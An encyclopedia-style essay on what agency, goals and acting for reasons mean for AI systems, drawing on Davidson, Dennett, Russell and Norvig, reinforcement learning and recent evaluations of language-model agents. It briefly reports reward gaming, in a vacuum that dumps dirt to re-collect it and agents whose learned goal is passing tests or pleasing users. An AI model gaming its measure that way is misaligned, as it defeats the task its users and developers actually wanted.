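# Artificial agency and human agency: how the philosophy of action applies to AI systems

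## What do philosophers and AI researchers mean by an agent?

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to you. In this field, an *agent* is anything that can act, and an *action* is what an agent does. AI researchers use the same words for computer systems. They call any system an agent if it takes in observations and selects outputs that affect what it observes next. Companies now sell "AI agents" that write code, manage files and make purchases. People disagree about whether such systems act in the philosophers' sense, and about whether any agency the systems have comes from human beings.

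The word "agent" is older than its use in either the philosophy of action or AI research. Its earliest recorded use in English is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, it meant a force capable of acting on matter. A fire that burns a log is an agent in that sense, but not in the narrower sense that philosophers of action use.

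### Doing something and having it happen

A person's arm may go up because she raised it, to vote or to hail a taxi. It may also go up because somebody tickled her in her sleep, which is the contrasting case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it.

The usual answer since the middle of the last century runs through intentional action, meaning, roughly, doing something on purpose. Schlosser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, traces what he calls the standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this conception an event is an action if and only if it is intentional under some description. The last three words matter. You turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar you knew nothing about. "Turning on the light" and "alerting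 the burglar" describe one event, and you meant to do only the first. Alerting the burglar is still something you did, though unintentionally, because the event was intentional under the other description. No description of the sleeper's arm makes its movement something she meant to do, so it is not her action at all. (Alvin Goldman counts the burglar case as two actions, the second generated by the first, but for him too the unintentional action depends on an intentional one.)

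The second part of the standard conception ties acting intentionally to acting for a reason. A person who acts for a reason has a goal and some view of how to reach it. For example, I want light and think this switch will give me light, so I press it. Anscombe and the early Davidson took acting intentionally and acting for a reason to be the same thing. Most later philosophers hold the weaker view that people who act intentionally typically do so for a reason.

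The standard conception of agency leaves open what makes an action intentional. According to Davidson's causal theory of action, the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions must cause the behaviour in the right way. Anscombe instead appealed to a special kind of knowledge that agents have of what they are doing.

Some philosophers reject the standard conception of agency. A few think an agent can start an action spontaneously, with no reason or prior intention. Others point to simple organisms, which seem to act without representing the world or their goals. Schlosser accommodates these organisms by treating the standard conception as an account of one central kind of agency, which leaves room for simpler and richer kinds. On this reading, a machine that does not meet the standard conception may still be a simpler kind of agent.

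*Intention* and *intentionality* are easily confused. An intention is a state that settles an agent on doing something and guides how the agent does it. Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, so it has intentionality, but nobody intends anything merely by believing it. "Intentional" is the adjective for both words, and writers switch between the two meanings. Schlosser uses "intentionality" for the purposiveness of intentional action, and a few pages later uses "intentional mental states" for states with content. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes intentionality as the ability to act for reasons. The philosopher Christian List combines the two ideas in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), where he defines an intentional agent as an entity that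 can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of intentional states such as beliefs and desires. But showing that a language model's sentences are about trains does not show that the model ever does anything on purpose, so it is safest to use "intentionality" only for aboutness.

### The agent in AI research

AI textbooks count many things as agents that List's definition would exclude. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce effects. A person perceives with eyes and acts with hands, while a program receives keystrokes and files and acts by writing to a screen or sending data over a network. An agent's behaviour is completely described by its *agent function*, a table that gives an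 action for every possible history of inputs. Their smallest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square.

The same chapter defines a *rational* agent as one that selects the action it can expect to score highest on a performance measure, given its inputs so far and its built-in knowledge. The designer normally supplies the measure, and can get it wrong. If the measure counts dirt collected, the vacuum cleaner can maximise it by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

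These definitions don't mention beliefs, desires or intentions. Russell and Norvig keep theirs loose on purpose, calling the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and declining to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Even a pocket calculator qualifies, since it displays 4 after someone types 2 + 2 =, though describing it as an agent wouldn't help anyone understand it. They ask whether it is useful to describe a machine as an agent, whereas a philosopher who asks whether the machine acts usually wants to know a fact about the machine.

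Reinforcement learning gives the textbook picture a mathematical form. In this kind of training, a system tries outputs and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that bring more total reward over time. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the loop between agent and environment in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. At each step the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, S, and selects an action, A. One step later it receives a number, the reward R, and is in a new state. The history runs S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. For a task that ends after n steps, the agent's goal is to make the sum R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ as large as it can on average.

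One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery level, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. It gets 1 point for each can and loses 3 if the battery runs flat. The textbook leaves the other quantities as letters. If a search finds two cans, a wait brings one, and a search on a low battery has a 40 per cent chance of ending with a flat battery and no cans, then searching on a low battery scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 points on average, against 1 for waiting. Recharging scores nothing at the time, but it lets the robot search safely afterwards. As long as a full battery sometimes lasts for more than one search, a robot that recharges will in the long run outscore one that waits, so the rewards favour recharging even though no one has written a rule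 requiring it.

The boundary between an agent and its environment depends on what the agent controls. Sutton and Barto count everything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and the calculation of reward, even if that calculation runs on hardware inside the robot. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it. In a footnote, they say that engineers would use the terms "controller" and "control signal" for "agent" and "action", but that they chose the latter terms because more readers would understand them.

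The systems that companies now sell as agents are mostly language models with tools. A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers turn one into an agent by putting it in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to search a website, then other software carries it out and adds the result to the model's working text, and the model writes its next request. The programmer Simon Willison reported in September 2025 that engineers had more or less settled on a one-line definition, a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four components in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026): the model; the harness, which holds the instructions and guardrails the model works under; the tools; and the environment, meaning the product the agent runs in and the files and sites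 it can reach. Users can also set permissions, for example letting the agent read a calendar freely but requiring it to ask before it sends an invitation.

Reward may have shaped such a model during training, but when someone uses it, they state the goal in a sentence. For example, Ana tells an AI assistant to book her a refundable train ticket for under 80 euros. The assistant gets a list of fares from a booking site, then buys a non-refundable ticket that is cheaper than the refundable ones. The purchase meets Ana's price limit but not her requirement that the ticket be refundable.

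The assistant is plainly an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition, because it takes Ana's message and the list of fares as inputs and acts by buying the ticket. The standard conception also requires that the assistant bought the ticket intentionally under some description, perhaps "booking a cheap ticket". If it did, then booking a ticket Ana cannot return may also be something the assistant did, though unintentionally, just as you unintentionally alerted the burglar. If there is no such description, the purchase is more like the sleeper's arm going up, and any action involved is somebody else's.

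*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns software engineers about the gap between the technical and philosophical meanings of "agent". It treats them as two terms, of which only the philosophical one implies anything about moral or intellectual standing.

### Two senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" is also ambiguous. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy", and reserves "agentic AI" for several such agents working together on longer and more open-ended tasks. Autonomy here means that the system works without human intervention while it operates. Engineers have used the word this way for decades. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, finds this meaning in definitions from the mid-1990s and complains that the new labels mostly rename old ideas. The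 psychologist Albert Bandura had already popularised "agentic" in 1986 as a word for people, who can act intentionally and exercise control over their lives.

Philosophers usually mean self-governance, or being directed by one's own aims or principles. Theories differ over what makes an aim one's own. Harry Frankfurt, for example, thought it depended on whether a person wants to be moved by the desires that move her.

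A system can have a great deal of the first kind of autonomy and none of the second. Ana's assistant might search, compare and pay while she is asleep, but that would not show whether the aim it pursued was its own. A nun who took her vows out of conviction has little operational autonomy if she needs permission for every errand, but she may still govern herself by principles she has made her own.

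Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in another sense. They hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own inputs, so a vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear is more autonomous than one with a fixed route. Autonomy in this sense depends on where the machine's knowledge comes from, and its goal of a clean floor may still be the designer's.

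### Three levels of agency

On 22 May 2026 IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, held a symposium on whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by agency. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, argued there that people should stop treating agency as something a system either has or lacks. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that he proposed three levels of agency.

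*Minimal agency* is goal-directed behaviour by something that interacts with an environment and can adapt to some degree. It requires no beliefs, intentions or reflection. *Intentional agency* adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent represents the world and pursues the outcomes it prefers. *Rational agency*, which Sebo associates mainly with adult human beings, adds the ability to reflect on those states and revise them in light of reasons. This is a much stronger notion than Russell and Norvig's rational agent, which only has to select its actions well. Adjusting its search when a train sells out would count towards the first level for Ana's assistant. The second level would require it to believe that the ticket is cheap and intend to buy it. At the third level, it could also ask itself whether the low price was a good reason to set aside what Ana said.

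Sebo argued for separating the levels because they raise different moral questions. Minimal agency is enough to describe a wide range of living things, while moral status and responsibility have more to do with the upper two levels. He also warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than people, whose own beliefs and desires depend a lot on biology and upbringing.

The levels help show where the other speakers disagreed. Anandi Hattiangadi denied that current language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, so in her view they don't reach the second level. Xabier Barandiaran denied that they have even minimal agency, but he uses the term more narrowly than Sebo, for things that actively maintain themselves as organisms do.

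However, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, think agents more complex than a light switch are hard to rank on a single scale. They propose a profile of seven capacities instead: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and (operational) autonomy. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle scores low, but it still has a profile. Chai and Railton's worry about a single scale has some force, particularly for language models. Among animals, reflection seems to appear only in those that already have beliefs and desires. A language model can write a fluent paragraph weighing its reasons, which looks like the top level, but philosophers still disagree about whether it has any beliefs. Sebo's levels remain useful as long as one checks each separately and does not treat signs of a higher level as proof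 of the lower ones.

### Four senses of "derivative"

People who call the agency of AI systems derivative mean that the systems have it only because of their relation to other agents, namely human beings. The relation could be any of four:

- The word: people call the system an "agent" by extension from the human case.
- The goals: what the system pursues originates with human beings.
- The behaviour: what the system does imitates what human beings do.
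- The authority: the system may act for someone only because a human being has delegated that power to it.

Ana's assistant could be derivative in all these ways. It does a job that used to belong to a travel agent, pursues an aim that Ana gave it, runs on a model that learned from text people wrote, and can spend her money because she allowed it to. Other systems are derivative in some of these ways but not others. Chai and Railton describe how AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go, learned by playing against itself. Its developers decided that it should win at chess, but it had no human games to imitate.

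## What does it take for a system to have goals?

People naturally describe AlphaZero as trying to win. They also say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees, though few would take that as seriously. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several tests of whether a system has a goal. The weakest requires only that describing the system as having a goal helps someone predict what it will do. Stronger tests depend on how the system came to behave as it does, or on what happens inside it when it selects an action.

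### Goals as good predictions

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, you use the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, you assume that the thing will work as designed, so you can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and you predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

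Someone playing against a chess computer who cannot trace its electronics can still predict that it won't take her knight, because it would then lose a rook that it "wants" to keep. A typical position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so the intentional stance rules out most moves even when it cannot identify the one the computer will make. The stance also works, in a small way, on the thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires consists entirely in being predictable in this way, so a system really has them if the stance reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour.

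This seems to let too many things count as having goals. Dennett himself raises the case of the lectern in his lecture room. We could predict that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He answers that this prediction gains us nothing, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. With the chess computer, the stance gives us predictions that we have no other practical way of getting.

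But what is practical for us depends on our limits. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything on Wall Street particle by particle. They could do this without attributing beliefs and desires to us, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing any to it. So it seems that we have goals only relative to observers who can't do the physics. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern that is really there. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers. But they would not see what those movements have in common with the many others, by other people, that would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly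 objective".

The reply is a good answer to the objection that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the stance attributes goals too easily, since it is also an objective fact that the stance works on thermostats. Dennett accepts this and holds that a person differs from a thermostat in having much richer connections to the world. A thermostat's mechanism has so little to do with heat in particular that an engineer could connect it to a water tank or a train, and it would control the water level or the speed instead. Suppose she gives the thermostat a way to detect shivering occupants, some information about geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. The more she adds, the fewer other jobs the device could do without rebuilding, and the better the grounds for saying that its states are about the temperature of the room it is in.

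### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes one way or the other. A *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, represents the goal: +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The next step is to say how a mouse with this goal would behave. It would be too strict to assume a perfect mouse, since a clumsy one may want cheese just as much. MacDermott and colleagues therefore construct a whole family of model mice, one for each average utility that a mouse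 could attain. Each model is the most random mouse that still attains its average, so it builds in no assumption about the mouse except how well it does. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The score comes from whichever model best predicts the real mouse:

MEG = max over m of E[ log m(d | s) − log (1/k) ]

Here s is the situation, d is what the real mouse does in it, and k is the number of options. The term m(d | s) is the probability the model m gives to d, and E is the average over the real mouse's behaviour. For a series of decisions, the terms in the brackets are added together.

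Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The model that predicts it best also goes there 90 per cent of the time. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the model's average is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Random guessing between two options gets log₂ ½ = −1. The score is the difference, about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their perfect mouse scores 0.69, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19.)

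The lectern scores 0, because it has only one option and random guessing predicts it perfectly. A reliable thermostat, which turns the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, scores the full 1 bit for each decision, as the perfect mouse does. A chess program can score far higher over a game, because it makes many more moves and has many more options at each one. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than behaving at random. When they enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the score of an agent that headed for it perfectly went down. On this interpretation, the score fell because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53, because avoiding the cheese that reliably is just as unlikely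 to happen by chance as reaching it that reliably.

The main weakness is that somebody has to choose which outcomes the utility function covers. If those outcomes include the system's own outputs, any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum score, because we can write a utility function that rewards exactly those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. If the outcomes leave out something the system pursues, its score will be misleadingly low. Ana's assistant, for example, may book a train one day and a hotel the next. Its behaviour shows a steady aim only if the outcomes include whether it followed that day's instruction.

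### Goals relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about a system's agency depends on choices of this kind, which together they call a *reference frame*. They adapt an account by Barandiaran and others, in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to what it encounters. In their view, checking any of these conditions requires a prior commitment. A stick in a person's hand can be counted as inside or outside the person's boundary. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the program's rule has to change.

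Goals are the hardest case. A rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing so. Abel and colleagues also cite a result from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the attempt to infer from a system's behaviour which rewards it is pursuing. A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. An observer therefore can't determine a system's goal from its behaviour alone, and needs a further principle to tell meaningful goals from silly ones.

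Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet it is a matter of fact that a train passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Similarly, once we choose cheese as the outcome, the mouse scores 0.53 bits whoever does the calculation. Some frames are also better than others. Giving the rock a goal adds nothing to our predictions, because we already knew which way it would roll. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames, but they leave open whether it is the right one and have yet to define frames mathematically. Their argument does show that "does this language model have goals?" is an incomplete question until we specify which outcomes we have in mind and whether we mean the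 model alone or the model with its tools.

### Learning what leads to what

Dennett's test and the measure built on it depend only on what a system does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that the system's history also matters. He begins with Fred Dretske's theory that agents have to learn. When a bird learns to peck at red pellets, an internal state that correlates with red pellets comes to cause pecking because of that correlation. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with low temperatures, but its maker connected that state to the boiler, so for Dretske the thermostat isn't an agent.

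Butlin thinks that Dretske's theory is still too permissive. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned to do this by *supervised learning*, in which an algorithm compares the network's answer for each image with the correct label and adjusts the network towards that label. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions because this training gave it internal patterns that correlate with pandas and cause the output "panda", but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

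Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level by reinforcement learning. Nobody tells DQN which move was correct. It gets only the change in the score. Its moves also affect what it sees next, which AlexNet's answers never do, so a move that earns nothing may still be worth making for the position it leads to. To take account of this, DQN keeps an estimate, called Q, of the total reward to expect after each action in each state. After every move, the training algorithm shifts the estimate for that move towards

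R + γ × (the best Q in the new state)

where R is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing, that a prize worth 10 lies behind it, and that γ is 0.9. Once the system has learned that taking the prize is worth 10, its estimate for opening the door climbs towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. It will then open the door rather than take a coin worth 5 that ends the game.

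For Butlin, the mark of agency is doing something because of what it leads to, as the system does when it opens the door. On his *instrumental view*, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs and serves to bring about a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. In his sense of "goal", all and only agents have goals. An agent remains an agent after its developers stop training it, since its earlier learning still explains what it does.

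A network that learned by supervised learning to copy DQN move for move would not be an agent on Butlin's view, because its training responded only to whether its moves matched DQN's, not to what they led to. Butlin and Dennett disagree here, because the copy is exactly as predictable as the original, and the mouse measure would give both the same score. Which of them is right depends partly on what we want to know. The reason a system opens doors depends on how it was trained, but its training hardly matters if we only want to know whether it will open the next door. The case is plausible, since a small language model that learned to copy a larger agent's transcripts would be in the same position.

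In the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next word of existing texts, so its predictions, like AlexNet's, don't affect what it receives next. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent, however fluent it is. Developers usually then train the model with reinforcement learning. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI rewarded for replies that people judged to be good, but he doesn't say whether this made it an agent.

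The answer depends on what counts as one output. If the output is the whole reply, and the episode ends there, the reply can't affect any later inputs. That resembles a choice among slot machines, which Butlin says doesn't require agency. If each word is an output, each word becomes part of the next input and the reward comes at the end, as in a game. The case is clearer when developers train a model on whole tasks, as they now do with many agents. The model runs a search, reads the results, edits a file, and gets a reward if the finished work passes a test. The search is useful only for what it makes possible later, so this training is sensitive to instrumental value. Agents trained this way meet both of Butlin's conditions. However, the goal they acquire is whatever the training rewarded, perhaps passing tests or pleasing users, and finding Ana a cheap ticket is only the task they have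 been given.

### When the reward loses its value

An animal can learn which action is rewarded without having the reward in mind when it acts. Psychologists therefore use "goal-directed" in a stricter sense than Butlin's. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) count behaviour as goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. An action is a *habit* if the animal does it only because past rewards reinforced it, regardless of what those rewards are worth to the animal now.

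A habit and a goal-directed action can look the same from outside, so experimenters distinguish them by changing the value of the reward. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the standard test. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Separately, the experimenters give it pellets together with an injection that makes it sick, and it develops an aversion to the pellets. They then let it press the lever again but deliver no pellets, so it cannot learn from pressing that the outcome is now bad. The rat presses less if it was pressing to get pellets, but carries on if it was pressing out of habit, even though it would refuse a pellet.

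The same rat can act out of habit or for a goal, depending on its training. Long practice tends to turn actions into habits. In one of the experiments that Bouton reviews, rats that earned a pellet every time a tone sounded formed a habit, whereas rats that earned one on only half the tones kept pressing for the sake of the pellets. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. People form habits too. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, give the example of a learner driver, who has to plan each manoeuvre at first but later changes gear without thinking.

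Reinforcement learning has a counterpart to each kind of control. A *model-free* system stores a value for each action. A *model-based* system stores what each action leads to and, separately, what each outcome is worth, and it combines the two when it chooses. In a maze where turning left leads to cheese worth 10 and turning right leads to water worth 4, both systems learn to turn left. If the cheese then becomes worthless and both systems receive this information before they enter the maze again, the model-based system works out that left leads to something worth 0 and turns right at once. The model-free system cannot use the information, because all it has stored for "left" is the number 10. If each visit moves that number halfway towards the reward received, it falls to 5 and then to 2.5, so the system turns left twice more before it switches to right. The model-free system's advantage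 is that looking up a number takes much less computation than searching through possible futures.

DQN has goals in Butlin's sense, but because it is model-free, it would keep pressing the lever. Butlin says he isn't trying to capture the difference between goal-directed behaviour and habit. Ana's assistant could face a version of the rat's test. Suppose that halfway through the booking, Ana mentions that her meeting is off but doesn't tell the assistant to stop. If it buys the ticket anyway, it is behaving like the habitual rat. If it stops, or asks whether she still wants to travel, its behaviour depends on what the ticket is now worth to her.

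### Tests of language models

Researchers have begun to test language models for goal-directedness directly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate it from ability, since a model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Their score compares three levels of performance:

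(actual − random) / (best that its abilities allow − random)

In one task, the model was given up to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model measured a block as a separate task, and used the result to estimate how tall a tower it should be able to build. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's measuring skill would allow 17, and it builds 16.5, then it gains 1.5 centimetres over random out of a possible 2, and scores 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

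Most of the eight models fell short of a full score, and all of them measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents. A model with a low score may also still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and it could have been pursuing that goal at the expense of the tower.

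In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small, freely available OpenAI model, move through grid mazes one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. This is a little like the rat pressing for food it no longer wants, although the model had not learned its attraction to the key in these mazes. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the attraction came from text about games, where keys usually mean progress.

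They trained a second, smaller network to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. It got about 70 to 75 per cent of squares right, and on average placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. If the model represents the goal in slightly the wrong place, a wrong move may be a sensible move towards that place. About 58 per cent of the wrong moves were the best ones available according to the decoded map.

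That is suggestive evidence for the stronger kind of goal, in which a system represents an outcome and selects actions to reach it. But the model's moves fit the map slightly less well than the real maze. On average, about 87 per cent of the moves were best in the real maze, compared with 82.5 per cent on the map. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity, and the moves changed only when they altered every layer of the network at once. It therefore remains uncertain whether the model uses the map to choose its moves or whether the second network found information that the model does not use.

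### Agency as a profile

If having a goal can mean so many things, a single verdict on a system loses a lot of information. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2024) describes agency along five dimensions. *Goal-directedness* is minimal if Dennett's stance is useful for the system, and high if the system has goal-directed rather than habitual control. A pocket calculator, which Russell and Norvig count as an agent, lacks even minimal goal-directedness because it doesn't keep seeking out any state. *Autonomy* combines the ability to start acting unprompted with reliance on learning, which is what Russell and Norvig mean by autonomy. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without somebody else carrying out the action. *Planning* includes Butlin's learned sensitivity to instrumental value and increases with how far ahead the system can plan. *Intentionality* is Dung's term for acting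 for reasons.

The table compares three systems on these dimensions: a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, a 2023 chatbot without tools, and a 2026 language-model agent.

| Dimension | Robot vacuum | Chatbot, 2023 | Language-model agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: keeps returning the floor to a clean state | Minimal: best predicted as aiming at accurate text | Keeps to a task through setbacks; how far its control is goal-directed is uncertain |
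| Autonomy | Starts by itself; learns the room but little else | Waits for a prompt; learned nearly everything in training | Works for long stretches after one instruction, or starts on a schedule |
| Efficacy | Cleans the floor directly | None: a person has to act on the text | Changes files, sends messages and spends money, within its permissions |
| Planning | Little: mostly the designer's rules | Writes plans for people to carry out | Makes plans, carries them out and revises them |
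| Acting for reasons | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Dung wrote that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone prompts it, and that language models lack even minimal efficacy because they only produce text. He made an exception for models "augmented in some way", and companies now sell such models. Efficacy has changed the most, because a model with tools can make a purchase without a person carrying it out. In Dung's terms, the person has gone from being in the loop, where she acts, to being at most "on the loop", where she supervises. He reserves high efficacy for systems that act on the physical world and gives game-playing programs a low score because their world is only virtual. An agent that spends Ana's money fits neither description well. The change in autonomy is less clear-cut, since an agent that starts on a schedule still depends on a person to set up that schedule.

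Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, quantify something close to efficacy. They measure *empowerment*, which is how much an agent's choice of action can change what it expects to observe next. They use it to distinguish agents with zero, intermediate and high agency in simulations of a T-shaped maze. An agent whose actions make no difference has zero empowerment, however strong its preferences are.

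Chai and Railton give a similar picture using seven capacities. They do not treat acting for reasons as a separate dimension, but they count expectation, the ability to assign an expected value to each available action, as a separate capacity. They agree with Butlin that image classifiers are not agents. On their account, a robot vacuum that maps a room by wandering about and turns itself on when it detects enough dust is an agent with a low profile. A chatbot without tools can represent far more than the vacuum and can describe elaborate plans, but it cannot carry them out. The July 2026 update of their paper gives current AI agents a higher profile because these systems act on the world and form, simulate and evaluate plans and sub-goals, even though people still set most of their final goals. Chai and Railton leave open how far such agents can get towards genuine logical reasoning, or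 reasoning about what would have happened under different conditions.

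## Do AI systems act for reasons?

A rat that presses a lever to get pellets seems to have a reason for pressing it, and so does an AI assistant that buys a ticket because Ana asked for one. On the standard conception of agency, an agent who acts intentionally typically acts for a reason. To apply that conception to machines, we need to know what acting for a reason involves, and most of the debate starts from Donald Davidson's answer.

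### Reasons as causes

Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) that someone who acts for a reason has a *primary reason*, which consists of a *pro-attitude* towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action performed is of that kind. A cook who adds sage to improve a stew wants to improve it and believes that adding sage will do so. Pro-attitudes include moral convictions and passing whims as well as ordinary desires. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing, and if he finally drinks one, the yen is part of his reason.

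A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. Davidson imagines a man who wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. His desire and belief explain why he intentionally boarded the plane marked "London", but he didn't intentionally board a plane to Ontario, so they can't explain his action under that description.

Davidson's second claim is that the primary reason causes the action. Many philosophers at the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, without citing a cause. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A driver approaching a turn knows he ought to signal, so he has a reason to raise his arm. He raises it, but he may be waving to a friend. According to Davidson, he is signalling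 only if his reason to signal causes his arm to go up.

The theory doesn't require deliberation. In *Intending* (1978), Davidson says that a person who acts with an intention must have attitudes from which she could have reasoned her way to the action, if she had been aware of them and had the time. So a machine could act for a reason without first working through an argument. It could also write out an argument before acting and still not act for the reasons in it.

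### "In the right way"

Davidson also found the best-known problem for his theory. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), he describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement they give him a reason to make, but he never chose to make it. As the philosopher Bill Brewer puts it, the climber has a reason to let go, but that isn't why he lets go.

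Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. The chain can also go wrong later. In an example from Daniel Bennett, a gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. Unlike the climber, who did nothing intentionally, the gunman fired intentionally. To exclude both cases, Davidson added that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", but he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

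In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil reviews several attempts to do better. One requires events to follow the agent's plan. But events nearly always differ from a plan in some detail, and plans leave most details out. Keil compares a plan to a novel. Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about whether she has one. Similarly, the gunman's plan didn't mention pigs, so strictly the pigs didn't contradict it.

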